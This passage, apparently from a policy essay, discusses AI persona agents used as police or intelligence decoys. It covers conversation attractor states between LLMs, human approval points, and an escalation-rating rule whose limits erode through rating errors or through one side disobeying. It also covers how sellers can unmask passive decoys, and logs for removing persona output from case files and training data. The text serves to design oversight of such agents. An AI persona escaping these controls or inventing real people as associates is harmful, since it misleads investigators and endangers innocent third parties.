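Newer models can repeat a style rather than a phrase. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models met, one often pulled the other towards its own style. Claude Haiku led its partners to comment on the conversation itself. Earlier tests by Anthropic, which Ko and Geiping cite, found that in about 90 per cent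 or more of their conversations, copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted into philosophy and then into thanking each other. Two decoys could similarly settle into encouraging each other while every message contained something new.

The software could detect two baiting bots talking to each other by checking whether the last 100 messages had produced a new verifiable fact, such as a wallet address or a telephone number. The bots would fail this test because neither has a real account to offer. Many real scammers would also fail it during their first days of small talk, so the software should pause the conversation and alert a person, who can let it resume.

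### Review before a case advances

A mistaken conversation becomes harmful when an agent obtains account records, makes a payment or arranges a meeting, so a person should approve each of these steps. Under the Ashcroft guidelines, an investigation generally became an undercover operation, which required formal approval, after more than three substantive contacts with a suspect. Several online messages could count as one contact, depending on factors such as their number, the gaps between them and changes of topic. This works for human officers because they need sleep, which creates gaps between their messages. Two AI decoys that never paused could exchange hundreds of messages before anyone counted a fourth contact, so their operators should count messages as well.

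Reviewing every conversation would take too long. At ten minutes each, reviewing 500 conversations a week would take an operator 83 hours. If only 5 per cent of them reach a step that needs approval, reviewing only those would take about four hours.

Before approving a meeting, the reviewer should also look for evidence from outside the conversation, such as a payment trail or an earlier victim's complaint. The gun example showed that an offender and a good decoy cannot be told apart from conversation alone, and this applies to human reviewers too.

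The operator may lose the suspect while waiting for approval. The FBI's rules therefore let officers continue an online contact for up to 30 days while an application was pending, if they would otherwise lose the contact or their credibility. They had to record every message, keep their online profile as limited as possible and avoid illegal activity. A persona could similarly keep up small talk while a reviewer decides. The researchers who ran LURE read every message before sending it, so human review of a persona agent is practical on a small scale. Nobody has published a test of whether reviewers notice that the contact is another operator's decoy.

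### Answering without proposing

Limits on conduct allow a persona to answer a contact but not to propose a crime, raise the stakes or recruit anyone. This rule comes from human practice.

US law forbids entrapment, and the Ashcroft guidelines went further. Undercover staff could not instigate a criminal plan unless an official had approved the inducement. The official had to be satisfied that the illegality was clear to the suspect, that the inducement was justifiable and that the offer was likely to reveal a crime. There also had to be either a reasonable indication that the suspect was involved in such crimes or an offer designed to attract only people already inclined to commit them.

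These conditions protect innocent people better than they protect other decoys. A decoy that poses as a gun seller supplies the "reasonable indication" itself, because it is scripted to talk like an offender. An official could follow the guidelines and still approve an offer to another police force's decoy.

Baden-Württemberg's rule has no such exception. According to the interior ministry's answer, published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's intelligence office may neither found nor steer an extremist movement, online or offline. The office also needs factual signs of extremism before it can use a false identity to collect information. The rule would stop two offices' personas from building a group together, but both could still join an existing group and reply to each other there.

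### Why two obedient agents cannot escalate

An operator can have software check every draft message against the rule. Suppose the software rates messages from 0 to 5: small talk (0), a hint (1), a particular gun (2), a price (3), a move to a private messenger (4), and a meeting (5). A persona may not send a message rated higher than the highest-rated message its contact has already sent.

If both decoys open with a hint (level 1), neither can ever reach level 2, because each needs the other to send a message at that level first. Profiles and advertisements count as opening messages. If the seller's advertisement names a gun, the conversation starts at level 2 and the buyer can reply at that level, but neither can be the first to mention a price.

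This rule fails if only one side obeys it, unlike a message cap. An unrestricted seller could move up one level at a time, and the obedient buyer could follow it to a meeting. Each operator should therefore add a fixed ceiling, such as level 3, that its persona cannot exceed without human approval.

The ceiling also limits the damage from rating errors. Suppose the software rates 2 per cent of messages one level too high, and the decoys always use the extra freedom. The limit can rise but never fall, so the errors add up. The limit climbs from level 1 to level 5 after four errors, which takes about 200 messages on average. Two decoys can exchange that many in an hour and 40 minutes.

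Even a perfect rating would restrain only the agents' behaviour. If the decoys kept exchanging hints at level 1, each department could still count every hint as new evidence and become more confident. The rule therefore also needs a message cap or a reviewer.

No public test has measured how reliably persona agents obey a rule against taking the initiative. People have a mixed record of following written limits. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) found comparatively few breaches of the undercover rules but many of the rules on informants. Written limits can therefore work for people, but this is weak evidence about language models. A separate program that blocks forbidden messages would be safer than an instruction in the persona's character description.

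### What passivity costs

A persona that never takes the initiative is easier to recognise. Suppose real buyers make some proposal about the deal in one message out of five, and a gun seller believes at first that one buyer in ten is a police decoy. After *n* messages without a proposal, the seller should put the chance of a decoy at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ)

This is 51 per cent after 10 messages and 91 per cent after 20. The seller can also test the buyer by asking what they want and waiting for an answer.

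The FBI's rules allowed officials to approve otherwise illegal activity to establish or maintain the credibility of a false identity, but never violence except in self-defence. A persona agent can recover some credibility more safely by taking harmless initiatives, such as changing the subject, complaining about work or asking for a photograph of something it has already discussed. A careful seller would still notice that the agent never brings up the deal.

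How much waiting hinders a decoy depends on its role. Waiting suited CHATTERBOX's personas because a fraudster expects to lead a victim, but a decoy posing as a buyer or recruit has to show some interest. Waiting also helps when two decoys meet, because each expects the other to propose something and the conversation stalls, which the check for progress can detect.

### Logs that make false evidence removable

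Messages between two decoys can do harm after the conversation ends. Either department may quote them in a case file, an analyst may count them as threats, and an AI company may collect them as training data. An operator can prevent some of this by keeping a permanent log of everything its persona writes, with the account's permanent number, the time, the model version and the message that prompted each reply.

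The persona cannot carry a visible mark, so others have to ask the body that holds the logs whether a persona wrote a post. An agency could do this before quoting a forum post by sending the account number and time. The log should also include the full text, because other users may copy a persona's post under their own names. A search can find exact copies, but it may miss a paraphrase or a translation.

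Some false statements are harmful enough to forbid. The Ashcroft guidelines required headquarters to approve an operation if staff expected to make false claims about a third person's activities without that person's consent. A language model that has to explain where its persona gets guns may well invent a supplier, and if the name belongs to a real person, the other department may investigate them. The operator could give the persona a fixed list of fictional associates and block any other name.

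Correcting a count with logs is easier than undoing influence. Suppose an intelligence office counts 1,000 posts that call for violence on a forum, and the logs show that personas wrote 150 of them. Other users wrote another 250 in reply to the personas. Removing the personas' posts leaves 850, but some of the replies might never have appeared without the personas, so the number of posts that would have appeared without them lies between 600 and 850. The judges in the NPD case faced the same difficulty with informants.

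Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry sees no danger that false accounts distort the public's view of extremism. It cites the ban on founding or steering movements and the constant legal and professional review of the accounts. Those safeguards limit the accounts' influence on others, but an analyst elsewhere could still count a persona's own posts as an extremist's. Only an exchange of records can prevent that mistake.

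Like the conduct rules, these logs extend human practice, and no public study has tested whether they can be used to remove a persona agent's output from other organisations' files. Training data is the hardest case, because the companies that collect it have no access to police records. After retiring a persona, an operator could publish a list of its posts so that companies could leave them out. But the list would show suspects how the operator's personas write and which groups they had joined, and it would come too late for any model already trained on the posts.
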